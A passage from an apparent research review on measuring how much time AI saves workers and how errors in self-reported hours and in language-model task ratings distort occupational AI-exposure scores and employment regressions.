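| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
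| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks that AI would have shortened most. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The tools have improved a good deal since then.

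Developers' belief that AI saves time could thus have been wrong in early 2025 and right a year later, even if their judgment had not improved. Some evidence suggests that they can tell where AI helps most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. This difference is uncertain because the intervals in the table are wide. If it is real, developers' opinions are more useful for ranking tasks by exposure than for estimating how many hours AI would free.

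A gain in speed is also different from a gain in value. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median answer was that AI had tripled their speed, but they said it had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These answers can both be right if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour, when it would have taken three by hand, hasn't saved two hours if they would never have built it without AI.

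AI models' estimates of how long work would take without AI have the same problem. Epoch AI asked three models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models estimated that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken over 24 hours. If the models are roughly right, AI has clearly raised output on those days. But the engineers would not necessarily have written all that code without AI, so the estimates don't show how many hours AI saved them.

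### Minutes saved in the British civil service

Between October and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant whose effect on e-mail Dillon and colleagues measured. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a working year.

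Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated their average daily saving by choosing a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. Nobody timed their work. The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range and counted the top range as 60 minutes, which makes the average too low if many people saved more than an hour. But the survey also seems to have missed people who made little use of Copilot. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, according to usage records. Counting one person in five as saving nothing would lower the average to about 21 minutes.

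The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those from 2,535 staff without a licence, instead of asking users to imagine a day without it. After adjusting for differences in jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This looks like an average per task, not a total, because the savings for searching and for writing e-mails were 26 and 25 minutes on their own. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 26 minutes in the larger trial.

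A comparison group is an improvement, but people got Copilot licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and the Department for Work and Pensions had no measurements from before the trial. If the volunteers were already quick at e-mail, the adjustments might not have removed that difference, which would then be counted as an effect of Copilot. The department also warns that all its outcomes are self-reported and that people tend to give positive answers.

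The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) combines diaries with observation. For one week in November 2024, staff recorded each use of Copilot, how many hours the task took and how many they would have expected it to take without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries. It also asked staff whether they used the output and whether they would normally have done the task at all. If either answer was no, it counted the time spent as a loss. For example, someone who spends half an hour generating an image they would not otherwise have made has half an hour less for other work, no matter how long the image would have taken to draw.

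These deductions cut the average saving from about 63 minutes per use to 27, across the 15 kinds of use for which the department published both figures. Spread over all the diaries and a five-day week, the saving is about 24 minutes a day instead of nearly an hour. The lower figure is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but perhaps only by chance, since the Government Digital Service made no such deductions. The deductions may also be too large, because work that people would not have done without Copilot can still be useful.

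Because enthusiasts might exaggerate in their diaries, the department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do assigned tasks. An analyst then marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes saved in diaries, before deductions | Minutes saved in diaries, after deductions | Minutes saved under observation | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 96 | 48 | 29 | Better |
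| Writing an e-mail | 12 | 12 | 0.2 | Better |
| Making a presentation | 48 | 0 | 8 | Worse |
| Analysing data | 120 | 36 | −4 | Worse |

Smaller savings are expected under observation because the set tasks had to fit into an hour, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Copilot saved time on summaries in both the diaries and the observed tasks. For data analysis, the diarists believed they had saved time, but the observed users were slower and made more mistakes. The Department for Business and Trade treats the e-mail results as similar because both savings are small, but the non-users under observation needed less than eight minutes per e-mail, so nobody could have saved 12 minutes on e-mails like those. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but they do suggest that the error in reported savings varies between tasks.

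### Hours saved in national surveys

In November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), they reminded AI users how many hours they had worked the previous week, told them to "imagine that LAST WEEK you did not have access to Generative AI", and asked how many more hours they would have needed to get the same amount done. About a fifth said four hours or more, and a third said one hour or less. The average reported saving was 5.4% of users' working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, it was 1.4%.

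The question is clear, and a single week is easier to remember than a typical one. But it covers all the work people did with AI, some of which they might not have done without it. A user who generated an unnecessary image could truthfully count the hours it would have taken to draw. The deductions in the British diaries suggest that this could matter a lot.

In the online appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming turn the answers into an estimate for the whole economy:

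productivity gain ≈ labour's share of costs × (hours saved ÷ hours worked)

The calculation weights both kinds of hours by wages, because an hour of a highly paid worker's time counts for more output. This raises the share of hours saved, which comes to 2.1% with revised survey weights. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.57 gives a productivity gain of 1.2%. The calculation assumes that workers use all the time they save to produce more. If they take it as leisure instead, as the St. Louis Fed notes they might, output won't rise.

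Bick and colleagues also compare the reports with experiments. They estimate that people use AI for 7.0% of wage-weighted working hours, so a saving of 2.1% implies that AI makes each of those hours about 30% more productive. The average in several randomised experiments is 27%. This is the best evidence that workers' reports can agree with measured savings, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how much people use AI. In the figures published in February 2025, AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours. Dividing the 1.4% saving by those limits gives a gain of between 26% and over 100% per hour of use. The reports are therefore plausible, but this comparison is too imprecise to detect even a 50% error in them.

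The experiments may not be the right standard for the whole workforce. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2025) that most earlier research had focused on the occupations with the largest time savings, and that savings are much smaller across a broader range of jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Workers who said that chatbots saved them time reported their average saving on the days they used one, choosing from less than 15 minutes, between 15 minutes and an hour, or more than an hour. The two economists used these answers to estimate an average saving of about 25 minutes per day of use, or 2.8% of users' total working hours. Because the middle answer spans 45 minutes, the average depends heavily on the value that researchers assign to it.

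Workers reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day in Britain, 25 in Denmark, and 2.2 hours a week in the United States, or 26 minutes a day over five days. These averages look similar, but the Danish figure covers only days when people used a chatbot, while the others cover whole weeks. All three also rely on workers imagining a day or week without AI, so they could share an error.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the Danish answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect of chatbot use on either two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who reported saving more than an hour a day earned no more as a result. They doubt that this is only because workers overestimate the benefits, since the workers themselves say that chatbots have hardly affected their pay.

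These records can't show whether the reported savings are accurate. If an office clerk saves 25 minutes on letters and spends them on filing, the clerk's recorded hours stay the same. In the questionnaire, 85% of users said they would spend more time on other tasks if a chatbot saved them time on one. Humlum and Vestergaard present this as what users do with the time they save, but users were reporting what they expected to do.

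### Why the estimates may be wrong

People may misjudge how much time AI saves because they mistake less effort for less time. Some of the developers in METR's first trial found work easier with AI, and many Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions said it reduced their mental load. If AI takes over the dull parts of a task, which tend to drag, the same hour may seem shorter. This would fit the developers' mistake, but the trial did not test it. Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether developers had knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. Researchers could separate effort from time by asking workers to rate both after each task and comparing both ratings with the recorded time.

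The developers' estimates also changed little with experience. They forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Perhaps they based the second estimate on what they had expected. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they could not check their estimate by comparing the two times.

People may also forget the work that AI creates. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone who remembers how quickly a draft appeared, but not the time spent correcting it, will overstate the saving. Checking time also varies between tasks. At the Department for Business and Trade, checking took longer than usual for 30% of presentations made with Copilot, but was quicker for 51% of e-mails.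 If people leave checking out of their estimates, they will exaggerate the savings on presentations more than on e-mails.

Some of the extra work AI creates falls on people who don't use it. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. Even if a pupil or colleague accurately estimated the time AI saved them, the estimate would leave out this work.

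Time saved on one task is also hard to notice when other work fills it. If a clerk saves 25 minutes and uses them for filing, the working day is as long as before, whereas going home early would give the clerk some evidence of the saving.

It has become harder to tell how much time AI saves now that AI agents can work by themselves for long periods. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and the agent runs for 40 minutes in between. If the task would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI has saved 35 minutes of the developer's time, but the result arrives five minutes later. If a survey asks only how much time AI saved, the developer could correctly give either answer, and researchers couldn't tell which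 one was meant. The 2023 labelling rule concerns the time a person needs, so only the 35 minutes saved should count towards a task label.

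## How reporting errors pass into exposure scores

Errors in workers' reports of their time change an exposure score only if they shift time between tasks with different exposure labels. A report can therefore be badly wrong about hours and still produce an accurate score.

In a 40-hour week, a hypothetical caseworker spends 24 hours on client contact, 10 on documentation and 6 on scheduling. AI can speed up documentation and scheduling (label 1 each) but not client contact (label 0), so the true exposure score is 16 ÷ 40, or 40%. This example assumes that the labels are right, so any error in the score comes from the hours.

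### From hours to scores

Let Δs be the error in a task's time share, meaning the reported share minus the true one. The error in the score follows in three steps:

1. The reported score is Σ (s + Δs)·a and the true score is Σ s·a. Subtracting one from the other leaves Σ Δs·a.
2. The true shares sum to one and so do the reported shares, so the errors must sum to zero. One task can gain share only if another loses it.
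3. Let ā be the average label of the tasks in the job. Because the errors sum to zero, Σ Δs·ā is also zero, and subtracting it changes nothing.

The result is:

error in the score = Σ Δs·(a − ā)

The score is too high if workers tend to overstate the share of their time they spend on tasks with above-average labels, and too low if they tend to understate it. If every task has the same label, errors in the shares don't affect the score.

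The third step works with any constant in place of ā. If the constant is ½, no label between 0 and 1 can be more than ½ away from it, which gives a limit on the error:

size of the error in the score ≤ ½ Σ |Δs|

The right-hand side is the total share of working time that the reports move from some tasks to others. If a survey puts 10% of the working week under the wrong tasks, the exposure score can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points.

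The caseworker's reports could be wrong in several ways. The 45% in the table is the median overstatement among the programming students, though nobody has shown that caseworkers make errors of that size.

| Reported hours | Client contact | Documentation | Scheduling | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 10 | 6 | 40 | 40% |
| All tasks 45% too high | 34.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 58 | 40% |
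| Exposed tasks 45% too high | 24 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 47.2 | 49% |
| Client contact 45% too high | 34.8 | 10 | 6 | 50.8 | 31% |
| Three hours of scheduling reported as documentation | 24 | 13 | 3 | 40 | 40% |

Exaggerating everything by 45% leaves the score at 40% and inflates only the hours of exposed work, from 16 to 23.2.

When the caseworker overstates only the exposed tasks, client contact loses nine percentage points of the week, documentation gains six and scheduling gains three. The score is wrong by nine points, the most the limit allows, because both tasks that gain share are labeled 1 and the task that loses share is labeled 0. In the last row, the reports misplace 7.5% of the week, but the score doesn't change because both tasks have the same label.

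For jobs whose labels are all 0 or 1, a short formula gives the effect of this kind of differential error. If workers overstate exposed tasks by a factor of *k* relative to unexposed ones, a true score of *A* becomes:

reported score = kA ÷ (1 − A + kA)

With a *k* of 1.45, the score can rise by at most 9.3 points, when the true score is about 45%. A true score of 5% would rise only to 7%. In the experiment with shelving and typing, the largest errors inflated the ratio of shelving time to typing time by a factor of about 1.8, and a factor of that size could move a score by up to 14 points. Differential errors of this size in reported hours can therefore substantially change the scores of jobs that mix exposed and unexposed work, but they can't make a job with little exposed work appear highly exposed.

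### Work missing from the list

Suppose the caseworker also spends four hours a week driving to clients' homes, which AI can't speed up and the survey doesn't list. The score is then wrong even if every answer is right, as with the receptionist's unlisted work. The week is actually 44 hours long, so the true score is 16 ÷ 44, or 36%, instead of 40%.

The same formula covers this case if the missing task has a reported share of zero. If the caseworker also overstates the exposed tasks by 45%, the score is 49%, which is 13 points too high.

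Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside one hour of an eight-hour day, so their exposure figures are shares of the other seven. If AI could help with none of the hour they set aside, a score of 40% would correspond to 35% of the full day.

### When frequent tasks are quick

Assuming that all tasks take equally long, as Bouquet and Sheffi do, also biases scores built from frequency answers. It gives quick, frequent tasks too large a share of working time, as it did for the clerk who logged deliveries.

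Knowing how long each task takes on average solves most of this problem but not all of it, because caseworkers also differ from each other. For any task:

average time = average frequency × average duration + Cov(frequency, duration)

The covariance is negative if faster workers do the task more often, as in the earlier example of two secretaries writing letters. Suppose half the caseworkers write 30 records a week at 20 minutes each, and the other half write 10 at an hour each. Everyone spends 10 hours on records. But the average caseworker writes 20 records, and the average of the two times is 40 minutes. Multiplying these averages gives 13.3 hours. Using that figure instead of 10 hours raises the score from 40% to nearly 45%.

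Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave out the covariance because they lack the data. They point out that workplace norms and the way managers assign tasks may limit how often fast workers do a task, which would weaken the relationship between speed and frequency. The covariance could even be positive, for instance if documentation specialists write more records and longer ones, and the method would then understate the time. One solution is to time a random sample of records instead of asking a sample of caseworkers how long a record usually takes them. Three-quarters of the records take 20 minutes and a quarter take an hour, so the average is 30 minutes, and 20 records take the correct 10 hours.

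### What a larger survey can correct

Suppose scores from individual caseworkers' reports vary around a true score of 40% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 25 reports has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, and the average of 2,500 has a margin of less than one point. If the caseworkers also tend to overstate exposed tasks by enough to add nine points, the larger survey will give an answer very close to 49%. It will look much more precise than the small survey because its margin of error is narrower, but both will have the same nine-point bias.

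The order of the calculation also matters when a researcher has each worker's hours. Suppose half the caseworkers report eight hours of exposed work and half report 24, while all of them correctly report 24 hours of client contact. The errors in exposed hours cancel out, so the average is the correct 16 hours. But the individual scores are 25% and 50%, which average 37.5%. Adding up everyone's hours before calculating the exposed share gives the correct 40%.

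### Levels, rankings and cutoffs

An error in a score can affect a decision, depending on whether the decision uses the score's level, its rank or its position relative to a cutoff. If a retraining programme covers jobs with scores above 45%, the caseworker's job, at 40%, doesn't qualify. Overstating the time spent on exposed tasks by either 23% or 45% would make it qualify. Omitting the four hours of driving wouldn't affect eligibility, since 36% and 40% are both below the cutoff.

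The next table compares two kinds of error in five invented jobs. In the third column, workers in every job overstate their time on exposed tasks by 45%. In the fourth, the errors differ from job to job and average zero.

| Job | True score | Score with a shared overstatement | Score with errors that average zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 38% | 36% |
| C | 38% | 47% | 43% |
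| Caseworker | 40% | 49% | 33% |
| D | 60% | 69% | 54% |
| Average | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| Jobs above 45% | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The shared overstatement raises the average and triples the number of jobs above the cutoff, but it does not change the ranking, so a programme for the two most exposed jobs would still cover the right ones. Errors that differ between jobs do not change the average or the count in this example, but they move the caseworker from second place to fourth, and the same programme would cover job C instead.

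Errors that average zero can also change the number of jobs counted above a cutoff. If more jobs lie just below the cutoff than just above it, random errors will move more jobs above it than below it. Suppose true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 35% and a standard deviation of 20 points, so that 2.3% of jobs score above 75%. Random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points would increase that figure to 3.7%. Lists of extremely exposed jobs are therefore likely to be too long, even if workers don't exaggerate on average.

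Two sets of exposure scores can have a high rank correlation and still differ in which occupations fall above a cutoff. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with the index they prefer for matching observed AI use, and the two rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.91. But occupations scoring above 0.5 employed 30.1 million Americans under the new index and 36.2 million under the 2023 scores. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared two sets of scores based on conversations with Claude, collected 14 months apart. The rank correlation was 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Neither difference came from errors in reported time, but such errors would also move occupations across cutoffs.

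### Estimating the effect of exposure on employment

Economists also use exposure scores in regressions, which estimate how much employment changes for each extra point of exposure. Suppose that ten more points of exposure really do lower employment by 2%. If the errors in the scores are random, and unrelated to true exposure and to everything else that affects employment, the regression will make the effect look too small:

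estimated effect = true effect × Var(A) ÷ (Var(A) + Var(error))

Random error spreads exposure scores out without making employment differ any more between occupations, so each point of measured exposure goes with a smaller difference in employment. Statisticians call this attenuation, and Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it the "Iron law of econometrics". If true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 10, the true scores account for 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, of the variance in measured scores, and a true effect of 2% is estimated as 1.6%.

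A researcher who doesn't know how large the errors are can still put limits on the true effect, but only if the errors are random. Hausman shows that the true effect then lies between the estimate and the estimate divided by R², the proportion of the variation in employment that the regression explains. When researchers compare occupations at a single time, R² is often only about 0.3, so an estimate of 1.6% could reflect a true effect of up to 5.3%.

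Adding more employment data doesn't remove the bias. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold explain in *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) that a larger sample brings an estimate closer to the value it would have with unlimited data, but measurement error may have moved that value away from the truth. Yin and Ogut's regressions use 13.1 million annual records of American workers, but the records cover only 553 occupations. An error in the caseworkers' score affects every caseworker in the data. Surveying more caseworkers about their time would help by reducing the random error in their score.

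Attenuation might suggest that measurement error at least makes researchers cautious. But that holds only for random error, and the errors in reported time probably depend on the type of occupation. Yin and Ogut give a formula for scores that stretch or compress the true differences between occupations as well as adding noise. They derived it for scores based on AI companies' usage data, but the algebra applies to any score. If the reported score equals λA plus noise, then:

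estimated effect = true effect × λ·Var(A) ÷ (λ²·Var(A) + Var(noise))

When λ is 1, this is the attenuation formula. The table gives the estimated effect as a percentage of the true effect, again assuming the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| How the scores distort differences between occupations | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Compress them by 30% (λ = 0.7) | 127% | 95% |
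| Leave them unchanged (λ = 1) | 94% | 80% |
| Stretch them by 30% (λ = 1.3) | 74% | 67% |

People overestimate the time they spend on short tasks and underestimate the time they spend on long ones. This makes reported time shares too even, which may compress the differences in exposure scores between occupations. But manual workers may forget more of their paperwork than office workers do, which would stretch those differences.

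Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, give a rule that researchers could use to measure the bias. They would need both reported and accurately measured scores for a sample of occupations to estimate how much the error changes with each extra point of *reported* exposure. If the error rises by 0.2 points, a regression on the reported scores understates the effect by 20%, and if it falls by 0.2 points, the regression overstates it by 20%. Bound and colleagues did this for earnings at the manufacturing company in the PSID Validation Study. The amount of error alone implied that regressions would understate the effect of earnings by 15 to 30%, but the actual understatement was 8 to 24%, because high earners tended to understate their pay and low earners to overstate it.

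People who know they are unsure may cause less bias than people who guess wildly. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider respondents who give their best estimate based on what they know. For example, someone who can't remember how long they spent on documentation last week might report the usual amount. The errors in such answers are unrelated to the reported values, so by Bound and colleagues' rule they would not bias a simple regression. But Hyslop and Imbens find that in other cases such errors can cause overestimates or underestimates, depending partly on what respondents know and how their errors are related.

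The errors may also be correlated with other causes of employment change. Suppose every occupation has a true score of 40%, but office workers overstate their time on exposed tasks by 45% and manual workers don't, so office jobs score 49% and manual jobs 40%. If high interest rates then cut office employment by 3% while manual employment holds steady, the regression will make it seem that every ten points of exposure reduce employment by 3.3%. If office employment instead grows by 3%, exposure will seem to create jobs. Both results are spurious, because all the occupations are equally exposed.

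Comparing office jobs only with other office jobs would remove this error, but also the real differences in exposure between office and manual work. If the standard deviation of true scores fell from 20 points to 10 while that of the random errors stayed at 10, the estimated effect would be half the true effect instead of four-fifths.

Dividing occupations into exposed and unexposed groups may not help either. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that an error unrelated to the outcome can become related to it when researchers cut a continuous measure into categories. Mostly jobs near the cutoff end up in the wrong group. A caseworker whose true score is 40% is much more likely to be put in the exposed group by mistake than a roofer at 5%, and if exposure affects employment, the two jobs will also have different employment trends.

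Even if workers in every occupation overstate their time on exposed tasks by the same proportion, a regression can be biased in either direction, because the error changes the gaps between scores while preserving their ranking. If everyone overstates that time by 45%, jobs with true scores of 5% and 10% will appear 6.8 points apart instead of five, and comparing them will understate the effect of each point of exposure by about a quarter. Jobs with true scores of 90% and 95% will appear only 3.6 points apart, and comparing them will overstate the effect by nearly 40%.

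Ogut and Yin (2026) try to correct for distortions of this kind by combining several scores in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*. They assume that each score is a different smooth function of the same true exposure, plus noise. When they matched six scores to 8.88 million records from an American survey, the estimated change in employment after 2022 differed elevenfold between scores, and a score based on patents gave the opposite sign from those based on language models. They dropped the patent score because it seemed to measure something else. For the other five, differences in the shapes of the functions add only about 1.2% of uncertainty on either side of the combined estimate.

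That figure is less reassuring than it looks because, as Ogut and Yin acknowledge, the method can't detect a distortion that all the scores share. The method also requires the random errors in different scores to be unrelated, which seems doubtful when the language-model scores are all ratings of O\*NET's task descriptions. If O\*NET omits the caseworker's driving, all of those scores omit it too.

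## How much disagreement comes from AI ratings and usage logs

Even with exact time records, an exposure score would depend on its task labels, and errors in labels can change the score more than errors in reported time. The caseworker in the previous section scored 40%, with 24 hours a week on client contact (labelled 0), 10 on documentation and 6 on scheduling (both labelled 1). If a rater decides that documentation also needs further software, its hours count for half and the score falls to 11 ÷ 40, or about 28%. If another rater leaves documentation at 1 but thinks further software could halve the time spent on client contact, the score rises to 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. Overstating the time spent on the exposed tasks by 45% changed the same score by only nine points.

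If the time shares are right and Δa is the error in a task's label, then:

error in the score = Σ s·Δa

Unlike errors in time shares, errors in exposure labels don't have to sum to zero, so a lenient rater can raise the exposure rating of every task in every job.

### One rubric, several models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer language models apply the 2023 rubric to the same task descriptions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. The mean exposure score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference, and pairs of models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% that way. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly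 exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

Much of this disagreement must come from some models rating more leniently than others. If labels run from 0 to 1 and the strictest and most lenient models' averages over the same tasks are 0.37 apart, those two models can agree on at most 63% of the tasks. But differences in leniency alone would leave the models' rankings of occupations largely the same, and Northwestern University reports that these rankings barely correlate.

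The choice of model also changed estimates of how exposure affects employment. In data on individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In data on counties, the estimate went from significantly negative to positive but not significant. Yin's opinion article *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) puts this more strongly, saying that one model predicts job losses and another predicts gains. An insignificant positive estimate is weak evidence of gains, but it shows that the finding of losses depended on the choice of model.

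In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate the 44 activities from the British skills survey. Rankings were much steadier here, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between the models' ratings. But the levels of the scores differed so much that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Henseke and colleagues also varied one feature of the rating process at a time and measured how consistently it ranked the activities.

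| What varied | Consistency of a single rating (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance, same model run again | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |

Updating a model can therefore change the ratings as much as switching to a competitor's. A researcher who reruns an old rubric on a new model can't assume that changes in the scores reflect changes in what AI can do.

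The British study collects probabilities instead of a single class per task, which may explain part of the contrast with the American results. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the original rubric, its answers agreed with its own probability ratings at only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses another rubric, and its occupation scores correlate at about 0.97 between models. Averaging over many tasks raises the correlation, which is 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks.

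Averaging across the nine models raises the consistency of the British ratings from 0.75 to 0.96, but it can't remove errors that all of them share. Language models probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, so they may repeat the same misconceptions.

### Credit for software that does not yet exist

The 2023 scores give half credit to tasks that need further software. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit and recalculated how many Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5. They used both the 2023 labels and newer ones from seven openly available models, which read recent news and research about each task before rating it. The last column combines the seven models' ratings, weighted to fit recorded use of Claude.

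| Credit for tasks that need further software or image abilities | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | Newer labels (millions) | Newer labels, fitted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the count at full credit is more than 13 times the count at no credit, even though the labels are the same. The count changes less with the newer labels because they put fewer tasks in these classes, 12 to 24% depending on the model, compared with 41% in 2023. Six of the seven newer models also class more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did, so the newer labels can give a higher or lower count than the old ones, depending on the credit. The columns also differ in task weights, because the newer scores use the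 frequency-based shares from Bouquet and Sheffi, but the weights within each column stay the same.

Data on AI use can show how much credit for tasks that need further software best describes current work. Bick and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with the share of workers in each occupation who said they used generative AI between August 2025 and May 2026. The correlation was 0.21 with no credit, 0.63 with half credit and 0.70 with full credit. But with the newer labels, Mouchel and colleagues found that giving less credit slightly improved the match with Claude use. A likely reason is that much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 now exists, so the newer models rate the tasks it helps with as directly exposed. If so, the half credit in the old scores is now too low to describe what AI can do, though it may have been reasonable in 2023.

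### Checking the ratings against people

AI ratings also disagree with those of human raters, who are an obvious standard for judging the models. Henseke and colleagues note that GPT-4's 2023 labels agreed with human labels for 66% of work activities, which is within the range of agreement between the three newer models.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of O\*NET tasks with people's ratings, but for a property other than exposure to AI. The model scored each task from 0 to 100 on how much it involves producing something, such as drafting a report, instead of judging it. Four people then scored a random sample of 200 tasks without seeing the occupation, the model's scores or each other's answers.

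The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores. Each person's scores had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with the average of the other three, and the model's correlation with each of those averages was higher, at 0.75 to 0.81. But two people scoring the same task differed by 24 points on average, and the four people's mean scores ranged from 56 to 74. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.48 for one person becomes 0.79 for the average of four, so even perfect scores could have a correlation of only about √0.79, or 0.89, with that average.

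In a separate check of 500 tasks, two other language models agreed with each other at a correlation of 0.99, while pairs of people averaged 0.52. The models' answers alone would have made the distinction seem far clearer than people find it. High agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their exposure ratings are right.

Gan also had a model score whether AI could do each task, but the four people did not check those scores. A similar audit of exposure labels would probably find more disagreement, because time savings are hard to judge. It would need timed tasks to check the raters against.

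### What goes into Anthropic's usage measure

Records of AI use seem to avoid the raters' guesses. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory published in March 2026, is based on what people ask Claude to do. Mouchel and colleagues set out the calculation:

1. A task counts only if Anthropic's records contain at least 100 uses of Claude for it at work. Above that threshold, more use does not raise the score.
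2. The task must also have a 2023 label of at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed gets zero, however often people use Claude for it.
3. A task that passes both tests gets a value between 0.5 and 1. The value is higher if people mostly hand the task over to Claude and lower if they mostly work on it together.
4. The occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by an estimate of the fraction of time each task takes.

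The clinic receptionist spends 50% of the time with patients, 30% on records and 20% on letters. If Claude users often do the last two tasks, with values of 0.5 for records and 0.8 for letters, the score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.31. If GPT-4 had rated record-keeping as unexposed in 2023, the score would be 0.16 with the same Claude use. If only the time estimates had differed, with records at 20% and letters at 30%, the score would be 0.34.

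The measure therefore depends on the 2023 labels and on Claude's estimates of working time rather than time records. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* concludes that a score combining platform activity with theoretical exposure can't serve as independent evidence of adoption. The 2023 scores will show some agreement with this measure simply because they are one of its inputs.

Mouchel and colleagues show how much the filter contributes. They calculated how often a task with recorded Claude use has a higher exposure label than a task without it, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The 2023 labels score 77% across all tasks but only 54% among tasks that pass the filter. So among the tasks they rate as exposed, the 2023 labels barely help identify the ones people use Claude for. The newer ratings do somewhat better among those tasks, at 64 to 67%.

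A zero in the Claude records is also ambiguous, because people may do the task without AI, with another company's product, or with Claude fewer than 100 times. Only 7.6% of the tasks in the comparison have a positive value.

### Changing the platform

Claude's users are not representative of workers as a whole. According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% of those in its business service. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of consumer conversations.

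Yin and Ogut used the same method to estimate the change in employment after 2022 with exposure scores from different platforms and dates. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude consumer data and by 0.22 points with data from 14 months later. They report this as a 1.9-fold range, and the estimates based on business use of Claude and on Microsoft's Copilot fall within it.

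Some of this range could be due to chance. The standard errors are about 0.04 points, and the differences between the employment estimates were not quite statistically significant, though the same test showed clear differences for wages and labour-force participation. The platforms also cover different occupations, so the samples ranged from 8.6 to 12.3 million records.

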